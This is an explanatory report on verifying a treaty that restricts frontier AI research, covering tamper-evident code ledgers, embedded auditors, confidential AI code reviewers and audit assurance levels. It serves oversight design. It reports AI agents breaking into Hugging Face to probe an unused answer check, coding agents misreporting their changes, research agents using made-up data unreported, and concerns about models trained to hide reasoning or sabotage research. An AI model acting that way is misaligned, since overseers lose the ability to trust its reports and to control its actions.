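Suppose an organisation declares a project on reading medical scans, but after some months the team drifts into general work on training methods. The code history shows a change to the rule by which models learn, which might be harmless. The tracker shows forty runs with the new rule, all on a language model. The scheduler log shows that the runs used 256 chips for a weekend, and the data manifest lists web text and no scans. A reviewer with only the code history would have had to guess whether the work had changed, but the four records together show a clear mismatch with the declared project.

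The records differ in how easily someone can leave things out. A scheduler logs every job that passes through it, while a tracker usually captures only the runs a researcher connects to it. An inspector can also check the logs against the computing power the chips used. Data is the hardest of the six to judge. Scher observes that improvements to training data could be hard to define and to detect, and that methods for proving which data went into a model still need research.

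Agent transcripts are the newest kind of record, and they can reveal why agents acted as they did. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, three outside investigators, including Cotra, spent six days on OpenAI's premises analysing about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that they concluded the intrusion was reconnaissance, in which the agents were investigating a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. Code and chip logs could have shown the break-in, but little about the reason for it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says the investigators' agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the inquiry did not extend to training records.

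Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own), wants outsiders to see a model's training records. MINT Research describes its proposal as having three tiers of access. An assessor would first test intermediate versions of the model, then read the training data and the model's practice attempts, and finally review each decision the developer made to branch a run, add a dataset midway or swap one practice environment for another. Apollo worries that a developer can make a series of individually reasonable corrections that together train a model to hide its bad reasoning. A research restriction faces a similar problem, because twenty small permitted adjustments may add up to a new training method. A reviewer can see this only if the organisation recorded the order in which it made the adjustments.

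### Registering plans before the work starts

Scher proposes that declared organisations register their research plans in advance. Ethics boards already approve experiments on people this way, and the US Food and Drug Administration does the same for drug trials. Both processes are slow, but an automated screen could be much faster.

Registration mainly prevents accidents, but it also stops laboratories from using accident as an excuse. If banned work turns up in a laboratory that registers its plans, either the verification body misjudged a plan or someone bypassed the system, which is itself a flagrant breach. But people are bad at predicting where research will lead. A plan to process scans more cheaply may end in a method that makes every model cheaper to train. Organisations would therefore have to amend their plans, and reviewers would have to treat most amendments as a normal part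 of research.

Scher proposes a similar screen for results before publication. Many researchers in the field post their code publicly as they write it, so the screen would change how they work.

### A ledger that nobody can quietly rewrite

Records are weak evidence if their owner can edit them before an inspection. Scher suggests a cryptographically signed ledger of code, borrowing a method designed for nuclear sites. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) presents that method with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of talks, but North Korea had good reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets. The scheme would let North Korea commit to a complete list on the first day and reveal it one site at a time.

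It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of digits called a hash. Anyone with the file can recompute its hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the file from the hash or find a second file with the same hash. Finding any two files with the same 256-bit hash by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

To apply the method to code, an organisation would hash each code change, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and continue until only one hash, the root, remained:

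parent = H(left child, right child)

For four changes A, B, C and D, with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)). The organisation gives the verification body only the root. If an inspector later asks for D, the organisation hands over D, c and H(a, b), and the inspector recomputes the root. If the result matches the root on file, D is exactly what the organisation committed to, and the inspector has learned nothing about the contents of A, B or C. For a million changes, the inspector needs only about 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

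Each entry includes a random number from the organisation, so that an inspector cannot discover a short record by hashing likely guesses. It can also include a random number that the inspectors have just issued, which proves that the organisation made the commitment after they issued it. The organisation signs a new root at regular intervals, such as every evening. Each signature also covers the previous commitment, so altering an old entry would break every later link.

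Git, the most common software for keeping code histories, already chains its records with hashes in much the same way as the ledger. But the owner of a Git codebase can rewrite the whole chain, and an outsider who never had the old hashes cannot tell. The ledger improves on this by depositing the root with someone else.

A ledger prevents later changes to what an organisation recorded, but the record may already have been false or incomplete when it was signed. Philippe and colleagues deal with omissions by dividing the map of North Korea into 151,200 grid points and giving every point its own place in the tree, even though they expect only 100 to 200 sites. If the United States suspected a particular valley, North Korea would have to open that entry, and an entry reading "nothing here" would invite a special inspection. Code has no equivalent map, and the closest substitute would be an entry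 for every chip for every hour, which would cover only the chips that inspectors knew about.

### Records on request and inspectors in residence

With a ledger in place, the lightest form of inspection is disclosure on request. The organisation keeps its meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing work, and inspectors ask to see a selection. Scher expects companies to accept this more readily than permanent auditors but considers the evidence weaker. Inspectors can strengthen it a little by comparing the records with the company's products. A product much better than the recorded research could explain would justify more questions.

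Scher also suggests an inexpensive supplement, having five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no banned research is active or planned. This would not stop a highly competent cheat, but it would make it harder for one manager to run a project for which nobody else is accountable.

Article IX would put resident auditors from the treaty's agency into selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A power plant does much the same thing every day, so an inspector who knows the routine will notice a departure from it. Departures are harder to notice in a research laboratory, where the routine is to try new things. But resident auditors can notice things that no log contains, such as a team that stops attending meetings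 or a room that nobody mentioned.

The closest AI has come to having a resident auditor is an exercise in which one METR employee spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic to test its internal safeguards. An Anthropic staff member had started the exercise. During it, the METR employee could not tell even a manager at METR how the work was going. A resident auditor at a declared organisation would have to keep that sort of secrecy for years.

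### Reviewing code without handing it over

Companies have good reason to worry that inspections will expose their research secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count at least two frontier AI companies that have had research secrets stolen, and suspect many more cases. An algorithmic secret may also be an idea short enough for an inspector to remember. The verification body needs secrecy too, because a company that knew exactly what the reviewer looked for could prepare for it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect both sides' privacy and that current methods protect the evaluator's particularly badly.

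An AI reviewer offers a way out, since both sides can arrange for it to forget what it has read. No one has yet built such a system for research records, but the published designs suggest five steps:

1. Both sides approve the reviewing program, including the AI model and the list of findings it may release.
2. The organisation loads the program into protected hardware on its own premises. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change it.
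3. The processor issues a signed statement with a hash of the program it is running. Each side compares this with the program it approved.
4. The organisation feeds in its records, which the program checks against the root in the signed ledger. The verification body sends in its confidential instructions and test material in encrypted form.
5. The program releases one of the agreed findings and erases everything else.

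The third and fourth steps answer Scher's question of how outside inspectors can know that the right review was done on the right code.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind tested much of this system for a different purpose. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced tests of a small Gemini model by two outside bodies, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. Software from the nonprofit OpenMined managed the approvals on both sides, as described in its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A trial in 2024 had used only public stand-ins for the model and the test.

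In the pilot, as in any such review, each side had to approve a program containing parts it was not allowed to read. According to MINT Research, each owner splits its code into small units and blacks out the sensitive sections. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden sections call only approved functions, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator still cannot read Google's code, but knows that the code cannot leak the questions.

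The engineers could not fit all of Google's code into this scheme, so some proprietary code ran without full inspection, which AVERI accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the statement about what the hardware was running. These shortcuts are tolerable in a voluntary test between partners, but in a treaty inspection they would leave the inspected party vouching for the system meant to check it. The method added less than 5% to the computing required, by the manufacturer's measurements, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The test ran on a single chip, and reviewing a frontier laboratory's records would need far more.

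The pilot tested a model, whereas an AI reviewer would use a model to read private material, which is closer to what Google does with its Recorder app. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (sysdesign-wiki, 2025) describes a small language model that reads users' transcripts inside protected hardware. The system publishes only totals, and Google adds random noise to them so that including or removing any one user changes the odds of a given published result by at most a factor of about 2.7. A compliance reviewer cannot use this protection, because the noise hides individual cases and the reviewer must find one project among thousands.

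Automated review would have to limit what its findings can reveal. A finding with four possible values, such as "permitted", "prohibited", "unclear" and "records incomplete", carries at most two bits of information, too little to reveal an algorithm. It also gives a government very little evidence for accusing another of cheating. Scher's example of a finding, that certain code implements a novel training algorithm, is more useful, but it would reveal to a rival that a new algorithm exists. The conference abstract *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit channel that limits how much information anyone can extract. Scher would call in human reviewers only when needed, but someone will still have to see some of the code whenever the parties dispute a finding.

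The other weak point is the hardware, because a state that wants to cheat has the machine in its own building and can attack it physically for as long as it likes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose small computing clusters that both sides physically guard, and list the unsolved hardware security problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government, but they are more hopeful about plain physical access, which they think can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. If they are right, early versions of confidential review would depend on guards and cameras at least as much as on cryptography.

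### Letting everyone see the research

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of this by giving up secrecy. In its Plan A, an agreement under which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, it recommends "total research transparency". Anyone could see nearly all the algorithms, code and documents of every frontier project, and members of the public could buy time on the research chips to run their own experiments. Only the models' weights, much of the training data, customer data and a few other items would remain secret.

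Under this plan, research would take place in special data centres, separate from those that serve customers. Each centre would keep secret material in one internal database and everything else in another. Anything requested from the open database would become public, but the centre could send out only about one megabyte a second. This cap protects the models, because sending out a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days even if it used the whole allowance, and the public would receive a copy of all outgoing traffic.

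The group compares this with three less open arrangements:

- **Filtered transparency.** Researchers and auditors from both countries work inside a security boundary. Approved reports, models bound for customer service, and the researchers themselves may leave.
- **Algorithmic security.** The researchers and auditors may not leave or send information out, so outsiders have to trust the auditors inside.
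- **A ban on research that needs large amounts of computing power.** Inspectors look for data centres and have no need to read anyone's algorithms.

The group's very rough guesses are that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The group admits it lacks security expertise. Taken at face value, the guesses suggest that filtering would keep fairly little secret, because researchers remember ideas and take them home.

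Openness helps with checking compliance because a cheat can try to predict what a small team of auditors will examine, but not what thousands of outsiders, some of them employed by competitors, will do with the same logs. It also weakens the motive to cheat, since a company gains less from a forbidden method if its rivals can copy it at once. The drawback is that secret projects can copy it too. The group accepts this because it fears badly designed regulation more than secret projects, and it would limit the damage by preventing new algorithms from being developed. The group concedes that companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the whole idea.

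Cotra supports it from experience. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used the models. The companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and could withdraw without a public announcement until they approved the report's release. METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment calls.

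In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that METR had to justify every question by an obvious link to the risk it was studying, so it could not make an open request such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a handful of people at METR could discuss the material, and when others saw it they quickly raised considerations that the first group had missed. A friend of hers compared the exercise to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. METR also asked whether the companies' models reason in a form humans cannot read, a question that a research restriction might well include. All four companies said no, and METR had to take their word for it.

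Much of this argument is against voluntary disclosure, and a treaty with compulsory access would address it. But a confidential review program that may release only findings both sides agreed on beforehand has the same flaw as METR's questionnaire, because nobody can ask about a danger they have not yet thought of. Parties could reduce the problem by letting the verification body add questions later, though each addition would require a new negotiation. Cotra calls total transparency a very tall order and expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, with more of them embedded in companies.

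### How much access buys how much confidence

Brundage and colleagues divide the wide range between METR's pilot and total transparency into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which they designed for audits of safety and security in general. The costs and dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | Typical access | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
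|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing a system from outside, plus some internal documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; feasible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial inside access, with samples of training logs, compute records and staff interviews | Anything outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
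| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to models, training data and detailed logs, with authority to examine any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks with tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection, several independent teams and short-notice visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

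Verifying a research restriction requires the higher assurance levels in this table. To confirm that an organisation did no banned research, auditors must account for everything it did, but at AAL-2 they still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can reach a true conclusion about a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one in the same company. They think verification between the United States and China may require AAL-4, which they said in January was infeasible with the technology of the time. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since a few million dollars a year is trivial for a frontier laboratory.

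An agreement also needs a rule for refusals of access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification. Under that rule, companies would benefit much less from redactions like those METR had to accept.

National law may create some of this access before any treaty does. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the United States, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Because these evaluators would have a legal right to be there, they would not have to protect a working relationship the way METR did. But they would work for one government, and a rival government would have little more reason to believe them than to believe the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit teams for AAL-4 may have to include security-cleared people from more than one country.

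## How an AI reviewer would examine code and experiments

An AI reviewer with such access could do either of two kinds of review that Scher proposes. One covers everything a declared organisation produces, including its product code. The other covers only training runs on monitored chips and checks whether they use "novel methods of relevance", meaning methods that are both new and important to frontier AI.

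### Screening all code or only the training runs

Screening all code could catch banned research early, when it consists of a few edited lines and a small experiment. But it covers only organisations that have declared themselves, and useful research can happen on very little hardware. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

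Reviewing training code can catch a new method when someone scales it up, even if it was invented outside the monitored clusters. Suppose a group with eight undeclared chips invents a more efficient way to train models. To build a powerful model with it, the group needs thousands of chips, and under the agreement inspectors monitor nearly all clusters that large. Anyone who trains on a monitored cluster must submit the code, and the reviewer checks that every algorithm in it either was already known or has no bearing on frontier AI. The group's method fails both tests, so the reviewer flags it without needing to know who invented it or where.

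The check does not stop a state from training in a large secret data centre. Scher still rates it highly because it would keep new algorithms off the biggest known clusters.

Inspectors would also have to confirm that the submitted code is the code that ran. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors re-run part of a declared job in a data centre both sides trust and compare the results. No such data centre exists yet, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to be hard to establish.

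### Collecting a week's work and setting aside the routine

Scher does not set out the review step by step, but the task suggests an order:

1. Collect every code change and run from the period.
2. Set aside routine changes.
3. Link each remaining change to its runs, their data and its stated purpose.
4. Compare the method with a catalogue of known methods.
5. Test the result against the rule.
6. Write a finding that cites the lines and runs relied on.
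7. Pass uncertain cases to people.

In an invented example, a laboratory's staff and agents make 40,000 code changes and start 6,000 runs in a week. The agreement lets the laboratory maintain its existing models and train small medical ones, but bans new methods that make frontier training more efficient. Change 4,812, which a coding agent wrote for an engineer, is described as "Add debugging tool to find corrupted training text", but it also makes training more efficient.

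Collection is mostly bookkeeping. The reviewer checks the week's changes against the signed ledger and that every job in the scheduler log points to a version of the code in that ledger. If a job ran on code missing from the ledger, the reviewer reports this before reading anything else.

Most of the 40,000 changes have nothing to do with training. They alter billing pages, correct spelling or update tests. To find the relevant ones, the reviewer checks which programs use the changed lines, which is safer than sorting by description. Change 4,812 is described as a debugging tool, but 38 of its 310 lines are in the program that trains models, so the reviewer keeps it.

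In a related system, described in *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), several AI agents compared research papers with their code and reported where the two disagreed. Adding a filter for trivial code raised the share of correct reports from 74% to 94%, and reduced the share of known mismatches that the system found by only about one percentage point.

Liu and colleagues also found that the same code can be trivial in one project and central in another. Code that stores a model's numbers at lower precision is the main contribution of a paper on compressing models, but a side issue in a paper on a new way to classify images. A compliance reviewer would likewise need to know a project's purpose before calling its code routine.

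### Reading the code against its description

The reviewer next works out what the 310 lines do. Training on one example takes two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction and the program measures the error. In the backward pass, the program calculates how to adjust each of the model's numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Most of change 4,812 records the error on each example, which helps find corrupted text because models predict garbled text badly. The 38 lines in the training program add an optional setting that skips the backward pass when the error is very low, since the model has little left to learn from such examples. The description does not mention this setting.

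Omissions like this are fairly common and usually innocent. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 changes that five AI coding agents had proposed to public software projects. An automated score rated 1.7% of the agents' descriptions of their changes as clearly inconsistent with the code, with rates ranging from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another. The true rate may be higher, because the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches people had found in a sample of 600.

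Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45% of them, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22% it left out significant ones. If 1.7% of its descriptions were misleading, the invented laboratory would produce 680 misleading descriptions a week. A mismatch is therefore a reason to read the code closely, but very weak evidence that anyone meant to hide something.

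AI systems can find such mismatches, but they miss many. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 real cases in which a published paper, usually about AI, differed materially from its code. They tested 22 models, and the best found 46.7% of the cases. The models did worst when the code contained an important component that the paper never mentioned, which is the flaw in change 4,812. A reader can look in the code for each step the paper describes, but has to pick out an important undescribed step from the many undescribed details that don't matter.

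Liu and colleagues raised the detection rate on the same 92 cases to 80%. Part of the gain came from a newer model, which found 59% on its own. Most of the rest came from having some agents look for the paper's claims in the code, while others started with the code and checked whether the paper described it. A compliance reviewer should probably also work in both directions, and write its own account of a change before it reads the author's.

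Size remains a problem because the models tested on the SciCoQA collection found fewer mismatches as the material grew longer. Half the collection's codebases held fewer than about 39,000 tokens, and a frontier laboratory's codebase is far larger.

Researchers have done more work on ordinary bugs, but their results differ widely. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models found between 15% and 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised in 350 code changes, and all eight did worse when given more of the surrounding code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), published the same month, reported a figure of about 40% and noted that AI reviewers often commented on different aspects of the code than people did.

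By October the best results were much higher. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested agents on 1,800 review tasks from 100 codebases. The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting a change and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards. But a month later, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported that the strongest agent tested detected only about a third of 584 known defects.

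These tests used different models and different bugs, so the figures do not form a trend. The defects in CR-Bench-v2 came from problems that users reported after developers had accepted the code, so they had already passed any human reviewers. The October study kept its tasks the same, and newer models did steadily better on them over six months of 2026. Even the best agents in that study sometimes failed to account for how code behaves across a whole codebase, and a training method may well be spread over several files.

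A banned method can be harder to find than a bug because it may work perfectly, whereas a bug makes the program go wrong, which gives the reviewer something to notice. On the other hand, a compliance reviewer can concentrate on the code that affects training, while a bug could be anywhere.

### Working out what an experiment was for

Code shows only what a program can do, so the reviewer would also check the runs to see how people used it. The experiment tracker lists 24 runs that used change 4,812, and all of them trained a small language model on ordinary web text. The new setting was off in six runs and on in the other 18, each with a different cut-off for "very low error". Someone looking for corrupted text would not need to try 18 cut-offs. The researchers also compared the finished models on unseen text, as they would to test a training method.

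The best run skipped the backward pass for 60% of its examples. If a forward pass costs 1 unit of computation and a backward pass costs 2, normal training costs 3 units per example. The new setting brings the average down to:

1 + (0.4 × 2) = 1.8 units

The model needed a sixth more examples to reach the same quality, so the fair comparison is 1.8 × 7/6 = 2.1 units against 3. The laboratory got the same model with 30% less computation, a compute multiplier of about 1.4. Finally, the agent's transcript shows that the engineer had asked for a way to find corrupted text and a way to stop wasting time on easy examples, but the agent mentioned only the first in its description.

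No study has tested whether an AI system can infer the purpose of an experiment from its logs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) comes close. It gave language models the first 20% of the log from each of 682 real training runs, along with information about the experiment, and asked them to predict the rest. The strongest models did as well as the best curve-fitting method on smooth data and better on noisy data. In a set of related runs, they could often rank the results before the curves separated, provided they were told what the researchers had changed.

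A reviewer needs this ability to connect a change with its likely effect. In the test, however, the prompt described the change, whereas a reviewer would have to identify it from the code. The models also lost most of their skill when the logs were sparse, so an agreement should specify how much detail each log must contain. Seeing related runs cut the models' errors on loss curves by 39%, so reviewers should read related runs together.

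In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for four kinds of faulty practice in projects by automated research systems, such as training on the data meant for the final test. With only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. With the code and logs as well, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the faulty projects but flagging 30% of the sound ones.

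The model was a small one from 2025, so current systems would probably score higher. The difference between the two conditions is the more lasting result. Luo and colleagues also found that the research systems sometimes ran experiments on part of the data they were given, or on data they had made up, without reporting this in their papers. A reviewer that relied on research summaries would have missed this.

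### Comparing the method with what was known before

To decide whether a method is new, a reviewer needs a catalogue of methods that existed when the agreement took effect. Published papers and open code would supply most of the entries. Companies would also have to deposit descriptions of their secret methods. Otherwise, a technique that a company had used for years would look like a new violation. These descriptions would be valuable to a thief, so the catalogue would need at least as much protection as the code under review.

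The reviewer summarizes change 4,812 as "saves computation by skipping the backward pass on examples the model already predicts well". It finds three catalogue entries for much the same technique. In all three, the cut-off for skipping an example stays fixed throughout training, while in the new code it moves as the model improves. Engineers might disagree about whether that is a new method or a minor adjustment to an old one.

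Current models are unreliable at such judgments. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models on papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. They kept only the easy cases, which were highly rated papers whose originality no reviewer had disputed and poorly rated papers whose originality no reviewer had praised. The models sorted these into novel and not novel, and scored between 61 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that counts both kinds of error.

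The verdicts also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Sternlicht and colleagues asked models to choose the more original of two ideas, deleting one sentence about human reviewers from the prompt changed one model's answer on 56% of pairs. Models that compared pairs also tended to do worse when an AI system had written one of the ideas, which is worrying because an AI reviewer would mostly read work by agents.

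Searching earlier papers improved the scores only a little, and sometimes lowered them. In one case, a model correctly judged an idea to be original, but dismissed it as a simple combination after receiving two papers that each contained half of it. Many real advances combine known parts, so a reviewer using a catalogue could easily make the same mistake.

Models also avoid firm answers. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) found that they tended not to call any research idea "not novel". *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models on the same collection of 1,381 ideas. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4 out of 5 and rarely identified the ideas at either extreme. A compliance reviewer that behaved this way would refer nearly every case to human reviewers.

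Checking compliance with a treaty is somewhat easier than the task in these studies, because the reviewer has to decide whether a method matches an entry in a fixed catalogue, rather than whether an idea is original enough for a conference to publish. The reviewer can also read the code, whereas the studies used short summaries. For large training runs, an agreement could require the developer to identify the catalogue entry for each method used, so that the reviewer would only have to check the match.

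People are still better than models at the hard cases, but they are slow. Sternlicht and colleagues gave a computer science professor 30 pairs of ideas, including 25 that their strongest pairwise model had got wrong. The professor agreed with the expected answer every time, but took about ten minutes per pair.

### Applying the rule and writing the finding

The rule bans new methods that make frontier training more efficient. Change 4,812 clearly makes training more efficient in a small model. Whether the saving would survive in a frontier model is unknown, because nobody has tried it, and whether the moving cut-off counts as new is debatable. The reviewer therefore marks the case as uncertain and writes a finding:

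- **Change:** number 4,812, described as a debugging tool; 38 of its 310 lines alter the training program.
- **Effect:** an optional setting skips the backward pass on examples with low error.
- **Runs:** 24, of which 18 used the setting; the best matched normal training with 30% less computation.
- **Stated purpose:** the description mentions only corrupted text; the transcript also mentions saving time.
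- **Closest known method:** skipping easy examples with a fixed cut-off; here the cut-off moves.
- **Unknown:** whether the saving holds in large models, and whether the laboratory plans to use it in one.

The finding gives exact lines and run numbers so that a person can check it quickly and the laboratory can dispute it. An official who instead judged findings by the quality of the argument would be easily misled. *Think-Probe-Respond* notes that models' reasons for a novelty judgment closely resemble those of human experts even though their verdicts often differ. Schopf and Färber found that models also tend to give longer justifications with more arguments than people do.

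A human expert now reads the 38 lines, compares the run that matched normal training with one where the setting was off, and asks the engineer what the setting was for. The engineer says it was meant to save money on a small medical model, which the agreement permits. The expert can confirm that the laboratory has such a project and that nobody has used the setting elsewhere. The outcome then depends on how the agreement treats methods that serve both permitted and banned work.

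### The untested whole

No one has yet given an AI reviewer a large organisation's real records and measured how much banned research it finds. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. They gave auditors complete records of small research projects, some of them deliberately corrupted. Both people and the best current models failed to identify most of the flaws.

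Results for the separate skills do not show how well a reviewer would perform a whole review. If a reviewer had to succeed at four steps in a row, and managed each one 80% of the time, it would catch only 41% of cases (0.8⁴ = 0.41). A research project that lasts for months gives the reviewer many chances, because it leaves many related changes and runs. But those chances are not independent, since a reviewer that misunderstands a method once will probably misunderstand it again. The real figure could be far above or below 41%, and measuring it would require a test on whole projects.

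### A precedent in car software

Engineers have successfully searched large amounts of code for forbidden behaviour at least once. Regulators used to test a car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software, legally termed a defeat device, that detected this pattern and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. On-road measurements exposed the cheating in 2015, before outsiders knew how the software worked.

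In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues then worked out the mechanism from the firmware, the software built into the engine's computer. At each moment after the start, the firmware compared the distance driven with an upper and a lower limit. A car that stayed between the limits was probably taking the test. The team wrote a program to find this kind of comparison and ran it on about 900 versions of the firmware. The program found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years.

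Contag and colleagues had a much more precise target than an AI reviewer would have. The official driving pattern was public and never changed, so they knew what the limits in the code should look like. They also had a confirmed example to start from, and the forbidden behaviour was all in a single program. By contrast, the 38 lines in change 4,812 have an uncertain effect on frontier models, and may be legal in one project and banned in another. The closest AI equivalent would be a ban on a named design, such as models that reason without producing text.

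The car study also shows that a search for one known trick can miss another. The team found a second kind of defeat device in a Fiat. It relied only on time, cleaning the exhaust less often once the engine had been running for about 26 minutes. A program that looked for Volkswagen's distance limits would not have found it.

### What people lose when they read summaries

The firmware team could examine one program at a time, but an AI laboratory's agents produce new material continuously. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 automated researchers that each write 1,000 tokens a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day, a ten-thousandth as much. If the number of agents grew with the world's AI computing capacity, by 2030 they would write about a million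 times as much as those people could read.

This estimate includes the agents' reasoning as well as their finished code, and it assumes that all 10,000 agents work without a break. The code alone would be much shorter, but the reasoning is part of the evidence, as the transcript for change 4,812 shows. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, Lermen's conclusion would hold, and people would see most of the research only in summaries.

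At ten thousand to one, a summary of a 100,000-word novel would be ten words long. A summary of the invented laboratory's week might accurately describe staff improving their debugging tools and checking their data for errors, but omit the only 38 lines that mattered. Summaries keep what is typical and can drop the rare thing a compliance reviewer is looking for. They also tend to lose the order of events.

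The verification body could avoid some of this by giving its experts individual findings with links to the original records, plus a random sample of the changes the reviewer had cleared. The sample matters because, as Lermen warns, people soon stop checking an automated system that keeps being right. A cheap model could do the first reading, and a more capable one could re-read anything doubtful before a person saw it.

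Even so, the human workload could be heavy. If the AI reviewer referred just 1% of the laboratory's 40,000 weekly changes to human experts, they would have 400 cases a week. At an hour each, that would take ten full-time experts for one laboratory. Reviewing only large training runs would need far fewer experts, because a laboratory starts few such runs and each uses one fixed version of the code. A verification body with a small staff might sensibly begin with those runs and extend the screening to everyday code as its AI reviewer improved.

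## Telling prohibited work from permitted work

The engineer who made change 4,812 wanted to save money on a small medical model, but the same 38 lines might save money on a frontier model. Research like this is called dual-use because its methods or results serve both a permitted and a prohibited purpose. Much AI research is dual-use because a training program works the same way whatever the model is for. An engineer can change a few entries in a settings file and use the program to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, explain a shop's refund policy or solve hard mathematics problems.

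Code alone will therefore rarely settle a borderline case. The experiment history sometimes will, but other cases depend on what people intended or what they later do with the result. The five cases below assume a rule that bans new ways of making frontier models more capable or cheaper to train, but permits safety research, upkeep of existing products, and specialised models.

### Training on human preferences

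In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that match those choices. For answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B):

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

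Safety researchers helped develop RLHF to make models do what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula. It also made models much more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A reviewer applying the rule in 2022 could reasonably have called RLHF both safety research and a capability gain.

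The code shows the training loop and the source of the scores. If the scores come from a program that checks mathematics answers rather than from a reward model, much the same loop does the kind of training that has made recent models better at reasoning. The experiment history also shows which questions the team used and which tests it ran on each version. A team that tests for false statements and harmful answers is probably doing different work from one that tests competition mathematics. Many teams test both, and then whether the work is prohibited depends on which result they wanted and where they use the model next.

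### An interpretability tool that finds waste

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model as it works. Suppose a safety team writes a tool that records how strongly each internal unit responds to different texts, to find units linked to deception. The tool also shows that a fifth of the units in some layers never respond. An engineer may be able to use that result to make the next model's layers smaller and train it more cheaply.

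The code looks harmless because it only reads numbers from the model and never changes them. The experiment history can show whether anyone acted on the chart, for instance by training a model with smaller layers a week later. Even if nobody did, the laboratory has still made an efficiency discovery by accident. The rule would have to specify whether having the discovery is a breach, or only using it.

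Interpretability research has already informed the design of a new model architecture. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Later that year, a team led from Stanford used simple tests of that ability in designing H3, an architecture meant to handle long texts with less computation than the standard one. A reviewer at Anthropic could not have predicted H3 from the interpretability code, and Anthropic's records would not have included the Stanford-led work.

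### Cheaper inference for an existing product

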